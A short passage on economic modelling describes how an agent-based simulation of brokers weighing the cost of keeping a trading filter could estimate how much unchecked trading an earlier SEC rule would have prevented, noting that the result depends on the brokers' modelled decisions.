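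Jackson and colleagues also mention the option of simulating the individual actors. A model of the brokers could give each one some clients, a cost for keeping the filter and a point at which it gives in and removes it. The model would produce a curve of how much trading went unchecked each year, with a drop when the SEC's rule took effect. An analyst could then move that date from 2010 to 2005 to estimate how much unchecked trading the earlier rule would have prevented, though the answer would depend heavily on how the model's brokers decide when to give in.
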